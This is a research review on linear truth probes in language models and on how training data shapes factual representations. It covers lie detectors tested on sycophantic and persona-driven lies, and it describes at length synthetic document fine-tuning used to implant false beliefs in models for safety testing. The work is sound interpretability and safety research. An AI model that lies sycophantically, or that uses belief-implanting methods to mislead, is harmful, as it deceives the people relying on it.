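The balance between t_G and t_P changes across the model's layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in Llama-3.1-8B each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 they explained about 0.33 each, and by the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture that Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 as a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

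The variance a direction explains grows with the square of its length, so the derivation above predicts that a probe trained only on affirmative statements will rank negated statements backwards while t_P is stronger, be near chance when t_P and t_G are equal, and work once t_G is stronger. Poulis and colleagues found roughly this pattern. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on other affirmative ones from layer 4 onwards. Its AUROC on negated ones was near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but it transferred well in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated city statements start out opposed, then lie at right angles, and finally line up.

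Reading a later layer can therefore fix the negation problem without any new training data, at least in some models. But it isn't always enough, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read from layer 52 onwards and still failed.

How well a probe handles negation also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues argue that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes, and that the inconsistency is in the language model.

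Their evidence for a trend with capability is suggestive but rough. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and used one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their scatter. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. A later layer might well have given a better result.

The model and the probe can also both be at fault. A model with a stronger t_P represents truth less consistently, but a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can still recover t_G. Bao and colleagues trained only on affirmative statements, so their result can't show whether Llama-2-7B lacks a general direction or just has a stronger polarity-sensitive one.

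Bao and colleagues also ran a control to check whether probes create the truth direction themselves. On statements about animals, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58.

### Asking the model to judge the statement

Most of these probes read the hidden states of a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with adding an instruction, "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the instruction were almost at right angles to each other. Directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned. A probe trained on bare statements could lose much of its accuracy at some layers when the instruction was present.

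Including an instruction in both training and testing improved some kinds of transfer. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts when both were given as bare statements, but it reached an AUROC of 0.96 when both came with an instruction. Poulis and colleagues ran control prompts to check that the extra words alone did not produce such effects.

Probes still transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the model's hidden states did contain usable information about their truth. Two-city claims are easy to check by direct comparison, while five-city claims require counting, and Poulis and colleagues think this difference in processing limits transfer. They caution that the harder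 tasks also have longer statements, so length could contribute to the poor transfer.

Adding an instruction to the input differs slightly from retraining a probe. The weights stay the same, but the model processes different text and so computes different hidden states. The truth signal itself may be clearer in these states, as long as every input includes the instruction.

The position of the falsehood matters for a similar reason. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations, each with the statement as the assistant's last line. In two 8-billion-parameter models, probes trained on the bare statements worked quite well on these conversations. When brief small talk followed the statement, the same probes did very poorly, and so did probes trained on the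 short conversations.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that the last hidden state contained less information about the claim once the conversation had moved on. They ended every conversation, in both training and testing, with a fixed phrase asking the model whether the conversation contained a lie. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly, but transfer among short ones got slightly worse. An unrelated closing phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit comes from having every input end the same way.

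A detector used in practice would have more trouble than this experiment suggests. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average hidden state for each format and topic before applying the probe, and computing that average requires a batch of similar conversations. A detector given a single new conversation would need another way to find the right cutoff.

### Training on many datasets

Researchers can use balanced data to fix a probe's errors on negated statements because they know what to balance. A broader approach is to vary the training data as much as possible and hope that the accidental cues cancel out. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, from trivia questions to summarisation. They trained probes on 41 of the datasets and tested them on the other eight, which covered three kinds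 of task that were new to the probes.

With Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on the eight test datasets, where guessing would score 50%. Training on the 41 datasets raised accuracy on the test datasets to 69%, and a difference-of-means probe reached 70%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%. With Mistral-7B, the difference-of-means probe was 77% accurate, compared with 64% for the best alternative, but with Llama-2-13B it was only about one point more accurate than asking the model.

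The number of different tasks mattered much more than the number of examples. Probes trained on ten examples per dataset did about as well as those trained on 800. This makes sense if the main difficulty is ruling out false cues, since a thousand more trivia questions would contain the same cues as the first ten.

Some of the gain may still come from the probe learning GPT-4's style in training and detecting it in the test data, because Liu and colleagues mostly used GPT-4 to write wrong answers for datasets that had none. Style probably isn't the whole explanation, because the probe also scored between 60% and 73% on three sentence-completion datasets that come with their own wrong endings.

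Other researchers doubt that a shared direction exists. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the directions separating correct from incorrect answers depend on the task and that linear classifiers fail to transfer between tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that hidden states contain many truth directions, some that work across most domains and others in only one, which could reconcile the two views. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of these directions, which would explain why it can fail elsewhere even though a probe trained on all the domains succeeds.

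The experiments behind this proposal used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other kind, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as the lie.

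The second kind of lying is an odd test for a truth probe because its labels count true statements as lies, so a probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would fail. Sycophantic lying is a fairer test, and probes fail it partly because of how developers train chat models. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

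The same research helps explain why measurements of the angle between probes can mislead. For two probe directions a and b, it replaces the ordinary cosine with

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the result is less surprising than it looks. If one probe is accurate on a dataset, another that gives similar scores will be accurate too. But it does mean that two directions nearly at right angles can still agree about almost every statement, because hidden states vary along few of their thousands of dimensions. Near-orthogonal directions are therefore weak evidence for separate notions of truth.

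A probe that succeeds on every domain after joint training may still miss a kind of lie absent from its training data, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* itself warns that "coverage is never guaranteed". The model also may not rely on the general direction when it answers. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing them along the general direction slightly reduced it.

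### Training examples that demand false answers

A more targeted approach is to find a cue that probes rely on and add training examples in which that cue predicts the wrong label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this for obedience. Chat models learn both to be honest and to follow instructions, so in most training data an honest answer is also an obedient one, and a probe trained on that data could learn to detect either.

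They built a test in which truth and instruction-following conflict. The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right brackets. With Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the eight earlier probes they tried scored below 0.4 on this test, so those probes were mostly detecting whether an answer followed the instruction. The eighth scored 0.956, but it ranked false answers above true ones on two of the other four tests.

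In the larger test, three models answered factual questions first as ordinary assistants and then as one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, giving 8,916 responses. In the original version, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. A second version therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt.

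The remedy was to add training questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, a prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labels "Yes" as true. The model assigns more than 99% probability to the instructed wrong reply, so the true reply in these examples is neither the likely one nor the one that follows the instruction.

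von Klinski and colleagues started with a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, in the style of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, and changed one thing at a time. The table shows the AUROC with Llama 3.3 70B, and each row includes the changes above it.

| Probe | Personas, original prompts | Personas, same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
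| Bare statements, final token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Reads the end-of-turn marker | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements placed in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Questions demanding false answers added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since the new examples teach exactly that distinction. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contains no personas. The largest improvement on the personas came from a simpler change, moving the probe from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the assistant's turn. This raised AUROC by more than 0.27, before any change to the training statements.

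The final probe also worked on two Gemma models, with average scores between 0.900 and 0.988 on the persona tests, but its scores for individual personas varied more. On Gemma 3 27B, it scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books when both answers followed the wizard's prompt. A probe that passes tests for known cues may still rely on unknown ones. An earlier probe, which reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", scored at least 0.99 on the obedience test and two similar tests with Gemma 4 31B, but only 0.171 on persona answers under a shared prompt.

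A probe that is better for one purpose may be worse for another. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when the user has asked for a falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* labels its pretend-to-be-dishonest examples the opposite way. More varied training data cannot make a probe satisfy both definitions on the same input, so the developer of a detector has to choose one.

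### How far a better probe can go

Using better training data, a later layer or a different token improves a probe by letting it detect a signal that was already in the model's hidden states but that the earlier probe missed. These changes don't make the model's representation any more robust.

This limits how much varied training data can help with changes in wording. A linear probe trained on a mixture of styles can't normally do better on clinical notes than one trained on plenty of clinical notes alone, and in the medical study even that specialised probe scored well below the level reached on textbook text. Haller and colleagues had already retrained their probes on each altered text, so the decline they measured remained even with the main benefit of varied data.

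Some of that decline might still be reversible without changing the model. The layer, the token and the instruction mattered a lot in the experiments above, so it would be worth repeating Haller and colleagues' test while probing every layer, ending each input with a fixed phrase and asking the model to judge the statement. None of the studies in this section tried that on misspelled or reordered text.

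One of Liu and colleagues' experiments did change the hidden states. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to judge whether answers were correct, then applied the probes they had trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one. Accuracy on the unseen tasks rose from 69% to 75% for logistic regression and from 70% to 74% for difference of means. The probes were unchanged, so the improvement must have come from fine-tuning the model.

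## Stating each fact in many ways during pretraining

Making the representation itself more robust requires changing the model. This can be done as early as pretraining, when the model learns most of its facts from huge amounts of text. The proposal is to show it each fact in many wordings so that it might learn the fact and not just the sentence.

The training objective gives some reason to expect this to work. Next-token prediction rewards the right word regardless of how the model arrives at it. If a fact appears in only one passage, the model can use any cue in that passage to predict how the sentence ends, and repeating the passage only makes the model rely more on that cue. Heavy repetition can also harm other abilities. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that heavy repetition made very small models worse even at copying a name from earlier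 in the same text.

### The synthetic biographies

The central controlled experiment dates from 2023. A model that knows where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned it from a biography, or from a quiz question almost identical to the one in the test. To rule out the second possibility, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and pretrained small models from scratch on nothing but their biographies. Each biography has six sentences, which give a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program picks each sentence from about 50 templates. An invented example in the same style:

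> Nora Elise Quill was born on March 4, 1971. She grew up in Dayton, OH. She studied at Rice University. She majored in Geology. She worked for Boeing. She was based in Arlington, VA.

After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people, such as which company a person worked for, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the biographies of these held-out people but not on any questions about them.

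When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. Yet it correctly answered an average of only 9.7% of the questions about held-out people. More than half of that average came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name. The model got 33% of those right. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, also failed.

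Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies while keeping the model and training settings the same. The table's third column shows how often a classifier could identify the employer from the model's hidden state before any of the six facts had appeared. Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5%. The last column is an average over all six attributes.

| Condition | What the model reads about Nora | Employer readable at the start | Correct answers, held-out people |
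|---|---|---|---|
| One version | the text above, every time | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | also "Nora Elise Quill has her birthday on March 4, 1971. She comes from Dayton, OH…" | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, one shuffle | "Nora Elise Quill majored in Geology. She worked for Boeing…", every time | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| One wording, five shuffles | the same six sentences in five orders | 97.0% | 70% |
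| Five wordings, shuffled | five wordings, each in its own order | 99.9% | 96.6% |

In the single-version biography, Nora's birth date, birth city, university and major all come before "She worked for Boeing". There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible cities, so the chance that anyone else shares both of hers is below 1%. The model can therefore learn that the person born on that date in Dayton worked for Boeing, without connecting Boeing to Nora's name. A question about her employer contains only her name, so the model can't use what it has learned to answer it.

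Rewording the sentences leaves this shortcut in place, because the birth date and city still come first in every version. Shuffling the sentences removes it when the employer's sentence comes first, because then only the name can predict the employer. With five shuffles, this happens at least once for about 60% of people. A single shuffle isn't enough, since each person's facts still have one fixed order. The 21.4% in that row probably comes mostly from the one in six biographies that open with the employer.

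To get the figures in the third column, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the model, apart from a small adjustment to its input embeddings, and trained linear classifiers on the last layer's hidden states just before each fact. With one version per person, the classifiers could not predict the employer until the token right before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. With five shuffled wordings per person, they could predict it from the beginning. For a second probe, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only a person's name. This probe's accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the fine-tuned model answered correctly.

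These classifiers identify a person's employer rather than detect whether a statement is true. They still matter for truth representations because a model that can't retrieve Nora's employer from her name has nothing to compare with the claim that she worked for Pfizer.

Varying the wording is only one way to create the link to the name. With five wordings in a fixed order, using the full name in every sentence instead of "she" raised the third-column figure from 5.5% to 98.1%. Adding questions and answers about half the people to the pretraining text also worked. The model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. It first learned the facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass the test.

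The benefit also spread to people whose biographies appeared in only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled wordings, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the celebrities with general text from books and Wikipedia did not help, so the varied text probably has to resemble the text it is meant to help.

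### Later controlled studies

Follow-up work has mostly supported the main finding but narrowed it. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with data on 20 million people and a one-billion-parameter model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses the biographies and also treats varied text as crucial for knowledge beyond memorisation.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated variety from repetition more cleanly. They reduced each fact to a pair of tokens and inserted 100 such pairs into ten templates, which generate random filler text with two slots for the pair. Each fact appeared about equally often in every run, but in from one to nine of the templates. Their four-layer models always eventually recalled facts perfectly in the templates where they had seen those facts.

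Recall in new templates depended on how the templates differed. If the slots were in different places, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates failed, even with more training. Low variety delayed recall slightly at most if only the filler changed. This fits the biography results, where changing the order helped more than changing the words. Models also took longer to learn facts that appeared in many templates. After 3,000 training steps, an intermediate amount of variety gave the best recall, and the most varied runs matched it only later.

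The most important limit on this method comes from a study of real documents, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They continued pretraining models from the open OLMo-2 family on ordinary web text mixed with 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in the models' original training data. Some runs repeated the original documents, and others cycled through the originals and nine paraphrases. A third kind of text, called auxiliary views, presented the same content as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page. Every run had the same number of tokens about the documents.

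The table shows the 7B model's results in the run closest to real pretraining, which resumed from a late checkpoint with the original data stream and a batch size of 1,024. The last column is the log probability of the right ending for a sentence taken almost word for word from the document, so less negative is better.

| Text about the documents | Factual questions | Inference questions | Near-verbatim completion |
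|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference here. It helped with small batches, where repeating the original text stopped improving the model after about 20 exposures and then made it sharply worse, while paraphrases kept improving it until about 40. Larger batches contain more unrelated text, which seems to prevent the same overfitting. Lee and colleagues think this explains why earlier results disagreed. Allen-Zhu and Li found large gains with batches of 96, whereas an earlier study found that paraphrasing hurt with batches of 2,048. Developers pretrain large models with large batches, so the large gains on the biographies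 probably overstate how much plain paraphrasing would help those models.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to robustness. A model that saw only the auxiliary views answered the most questions correctly but was the worst of the trained models at completing near-verbatim sentences, so it had learned more of the content and less of the wording. The reason may again be order, because a paraphrase usually keeps the original document's order, while a blog post or a list of questions rearranges it.

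Lee and colleagues also checked whether the model that wrote the views was leaking its own knowledge into them. They tried eleven generator set-ups with a 7B model, and accuracy on factual questions stayed between 38.5% and 40.5%. There was no sign that stronger generators did better. The benefit did grow with the size of the model being trained, from little at 1B to more at 7B and more still at 32B.

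### Rephrased text at scale

Developers now rewrite pretraining text in bulk, mainly because good text is running short. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a rephrased dataset of 486 billion tokens. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model with about one trillion parameters, has the clearest comparison of rephrasing with repetition in a very large model. The developers continued training an early checkpoint on encyclopedia text in three ways, then tested each resulting model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

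| Rephrasings | Passes over the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw text) | 10 | 23.76% |
| 1 | 10 | 27.39% |
| 10 | 1 | 28.94% |

Of the total gain of 5.2 percentage points, 3.6 came from training ten times on a single rewrite instead of ten times on the raw text. The repeated rewrite is no more varied than the repeated raw text, so variety can't explain most of the improvement. The rewrite may have been clearer, or closer in form to the test questions. Only the other 1.6 points came from replacing one rewrite with ten, and Kimi Team gives no margin of error. For the final model, the developers rephrased each collection of text at most twice.

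Other large experiments also change more than the variety of wording. *Recycling the Web* (2025) compares 7B models trained on 276 billion tokens. One was trained on 34.5 billion tokens of filtered web text, repeated eight times, and the other on the same text plus an equal amount of rewritten web text, repeated four times. The rewritten text raised the MMLU score from 42.6% to 49.9%. With 1B models, adding rewritten text also helped more than doubling the pool of raw text did. But the rewritten text went through its own selection from the same pool, so it may have added new facts as well as new wordings.

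Rephrased text is not a full substitute for the original. In *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), models trained only on rephrased versions of C4, a standard dataset of web text, scored 1.8 to 5.5 points below a model trained on the original C4. Models trained on an equal mixture of original and rephrased text scored up to 1.7 points above that model.

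*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tests how the number of rewrites affects a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens of real text. The model improved steadily as the number of rephrasings per document rose to 32. At 32, its prediction loss had fallen by 0.14 from 3.55, a modest gain for so much rewriting and about the same as it would have gained from 1.48 times as much real text.

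The return may also shrink as models grow. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters and measured how much an extra token is worth when it comes from repeating or paraphrasing text that the model already has. They fit the loss as

L = E + A / N^α + B / (D + ηD′)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fresh tokens, and D′ is the number of extra tokens, which are repeated or paraphrased. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and η is the value of an extra token relative to a fresh one. As D′ grows, ηD′ levels off at a ceiling, which Qin and colleagues express as a multiple of D.

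With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the constants fitted by Qin and colleagues give a 50-million-parameter model a ceiling of about 18 times D for paraphrasing and 11 times D for repetition. For a 600-million-parameter model, the ceilings are about 0.7 times D for paraphrasing and 4 times D for repetition. By extrapolation, they conclude that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion or more parameters.

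That result measures something different from the 7B result in *Recycling the Web*, which seems to contradict it. Qin and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary web text, and much of that task is predicting exact wording, which a paraphrase doesn't teach. Lee and colleagues' table shows that a model can get worse at near-verbatim completion while getting better at answering questions about the same facts. Qin and colleagues also used a small model to rewrite everything as questions, tables, FAQs or mathematics, formats unlike most of the test text. Their result is a good reason to doubt that paraphrasing can replace fresh text, but a weaker reason to doubt that it makes facts easier to retrieve.

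### Repetition, coverage and variety

These experiments appear to conflict with Haller and colleagues' finding that models' representations of truth are no more robust to rewording on topics that the training data probably covers well than on other topics. They infer that increasing the "number and variability of occurrences does little for robustness". But they did not measure variability, so their evidence doesn't support that part of the claim.

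Variety is the number of different forms in which each fact appears. It differs from repetition, which is reading the same text again, and from coverage, which is the amount of text about a topic. A thousand facts stated once each and ten facts each stated in a hundred ways could give a topic the same coverage. Haller and colleagues estimated coverage from perplexity, which can be low when variety is also low. For example, texts that always use the same stock phrases are easy to predict. If variety is what makes facts robust, a model's knowledge of a subject written about this way should be fragile.

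A comparison between topics could also miss a real effect if variety in one topic helps the model with another. In the celebrity experiment, varied biographies of some people made facts about others easier to retrieve. If something similar happens in ordinary pretraining, variety in well-covered topics would also help similar topics with less coverage, which would shrink the difference between them. A controlled experiment avoids these problems because the researcher changes the wording and holds the facts fixed. It therefore gives much stronger evidence about whether variety can matter than a correlation across topics does.

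### Separability after varied training

None of these pretraining studies tested whether varied text makes true and false statements easier to separate, in the original wording or after a surface change. They measured answers to questions, the readability of particular attributes, or prediction loss. Some of the evidence on association-driven errors suggests that truth probes mainly detect recall. If they do, better retrieval should help, though this is an inference.

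A model may also learn its facts well without representing their truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and applied truth probes throughout training. Each training example contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In 99% of examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Representing whether the first attribute is correct therefore helps a model predict the second. They argue that false claims tend to cluster in real text too. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

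The models memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches. A linear probe could not separate true from false examples until about batch 7,500, when it abruptly began to succeed. Small models trained on English sentences about real people and places went through the same two stages. When every training example was true, the models whose weights were all trained never developed this separation.

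This limits what the biography study can tell us about truth directions. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contained no false statements, so even the model that answered 96.6% of questions might not have had a truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues did not vary the wording of their facts. An experiment could combine the two designs by pretraining models on the same mixture of true and false statements, with one wording per fact in some runs and many in others. It would then retrain a probe on wordings that none of the models had seen and compare the AUROC. This would take little compute at the scale of either study.

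## Fine-tuning on varied documents and paraphrased questions

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model, so most add variety by fine-tuning an existing one. They can train it on thousands of invented documents that all treat the same claim as true, or on many rewordings of a question, each paired with the same correct answer. Researchers have examined how the documents affect the model's hidden states, but they have tested only how the reworded questions affect its answers.

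### Synthetic document fine-tuning

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used invented documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B a set of 24 false claims, one at a time. The main motive for such work is AI safety, because a developer may want a model to treat something untrue as true during a safety test. False claims also make learning easy to detect. If a model gives 350°F as the temperature for baking cakes, the answer may come from earlier training, but an answer of 450°F probably comes from the documents.

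The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, the description names an invented discoverer, reports brain scans of traders and cites an analysis of 14 million trades. A language model then lists types of document that could mention these details, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It suggests ideas for each type, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. Revision helped most when it made the documents agree with the description and state the claim directly, and much less when it made them more realistic.

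*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a later use of the same process, with 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic documents, about 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. Without these two steps, the model tended to bring up the claim where it didn't belong. A model trained on claims about an ALS drug, for example, might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. The tag lets the model associate frequent mentions of the claim with the tag rather than with text in general. Training used the ordinary next-token objective and LoRA, which reduces compute by training small additions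 to a model's weights and leaving the original weights fixed.

The claims varied in plausibility. Nine, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, contradicted basic knowledge. Five were subtler, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Five were false accounts of events before the model's knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data ends), and five concerned events after that date.

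For comparison, Slocum and colleagues tried two other ways of changing what a model believes. One was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. They used the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The other was AlphaEdit, which finds a layer that stores an association and changes its weights so that, for instance, the model associates the ideal baking temperature with 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit handles only short associations, so they had to split each description into single-sentence claims.

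### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its hidden states for the claim resemble those for genuine knowledge. The table summarises the results, most of which the paper shows only as charts.

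| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks | mostly | rarely | mostly |
| Keeps the claim when challenged | often not | rarely | yes, unless very implausible |
| Ordinary truth probe classifies the claim as true | yes, unless very implausible | less often | yes, unless very implausible |
| Probe trained to catch implanted falsehoods misses it | rarely | rarely | only for the most plausible events |

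The related tasks never stated the claim. After training on the cake documents, the model had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. A second language model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth, and discarded unclear answers.

To challenge the models, Slocum and colleagues told each one that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage supporting the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often backed down, while the models trained on documents usually defended the claim with details from the documents' invented world. Longer reasoning made little difference. When they repeated the training with Qwen3-32B,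 which reasons before it answers, the model switched sides partway through in at most 10% of cases.

The method was least reliable on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage about it, so either answer alone would have been misleading about what the model had learned. The probability that the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted success fairly well, explaining about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

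Slocum and colleagues wrote all the documents in English, then translated their questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The fine-tuned model gave answers consistent with the false claim as often in these languages as in English. Judging by its answers, the model had therefore learned more than a set of English sentences. However, the prompted model did equally well, so Llama's existing ability to work across languages explains much of this result.

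### Probes on implanted claims

The hidden-state tests used two kinds of probe. Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary truth probe on the edited model, using 200 true and false statements that assign real-world entities to categories. The probe used the hidden state at the final token in layer 35. They then applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claim, once with the true answer and once with the false one. A question counted as evidence of belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

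This happened for most claims after document training, but also after prompting. The prompting result makes the test less convincing, because the prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged. The probe may partly detect claims the model is temporarily treating as true. Slocum and colleagues found some support for this, since adding the instruction to reason from first principles changed the probe's results more for the prompted models than for those trained on documents.

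The probe's results also depended on format. When the same claims appeared as short chat answers instead of multiple-choice letters, the probe detected weaker signs of belief. It also misclassified many claims in the unedited model, so at least part of the change probably came from the probe transferring poorly to the new format.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for anything that might distinguish implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics with no implanted claims. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The training labels marked the implanted falsehoods as false, so the probe could learn whatever they had in common. Including implanted true claims made the probe less likely to rely only on traces of synthetic training.

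The probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the false events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. The three earlier events are stronger evidence than the later ones because the model's original training data contradicted them. The model had no such data about the later events, and it often treated the false versions as plausible even before fine-tuning.

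Slocum and colleagues describe these claims as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, which is stronger than their test supports. The probe had to find one direction that worked on a topic absent from its training data, so a direction specific to a single implanted claim could still exist. Even when a probe can distinguish implanted claims from genuine knowledge, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. The researchers decomposed a probe of this kind into simpler features and found that some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal something is. Their synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than web text does, so the probe may have detected the style of the documents.

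Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from the middle of the network into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the model processed a false claim. These words were prominent in the original Qwen3-8B. In a model trained on documents about one claim, they were much weaker for that claim but remained for other false claims. This result agrees with the probe results without relying on a trained truth probe, and it suggests that the change is fairly specific to the implanted claim.

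Sutradhar and Roger also found that training on documents about a single false claim can weaken a model's broader ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones. They asked each model whether 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones were real or fictional. Training narrowed the gap between the two groups' average probabilities of "real". Scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed, so ordinary tests can miss this side effect. Documents about true facts might not cause it, but Sutradhar and Roger implanted only false claims in this part of their work.

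These results show that fine-tuning can move a claim to the "true" side of a distinction the model already makes, but not that the distinction itself becomes more robust. Slocum and colleagues ran their probes on two formats but not on misspelled, reordered or translated claims, and their test in other languages measured only the model's answers.

### Diverse documents or mere paraphrases

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether varied documents matter. They kept the training set at 40,000 documents and changed the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. In the least varied set, all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of the original description. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved performance on tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly.

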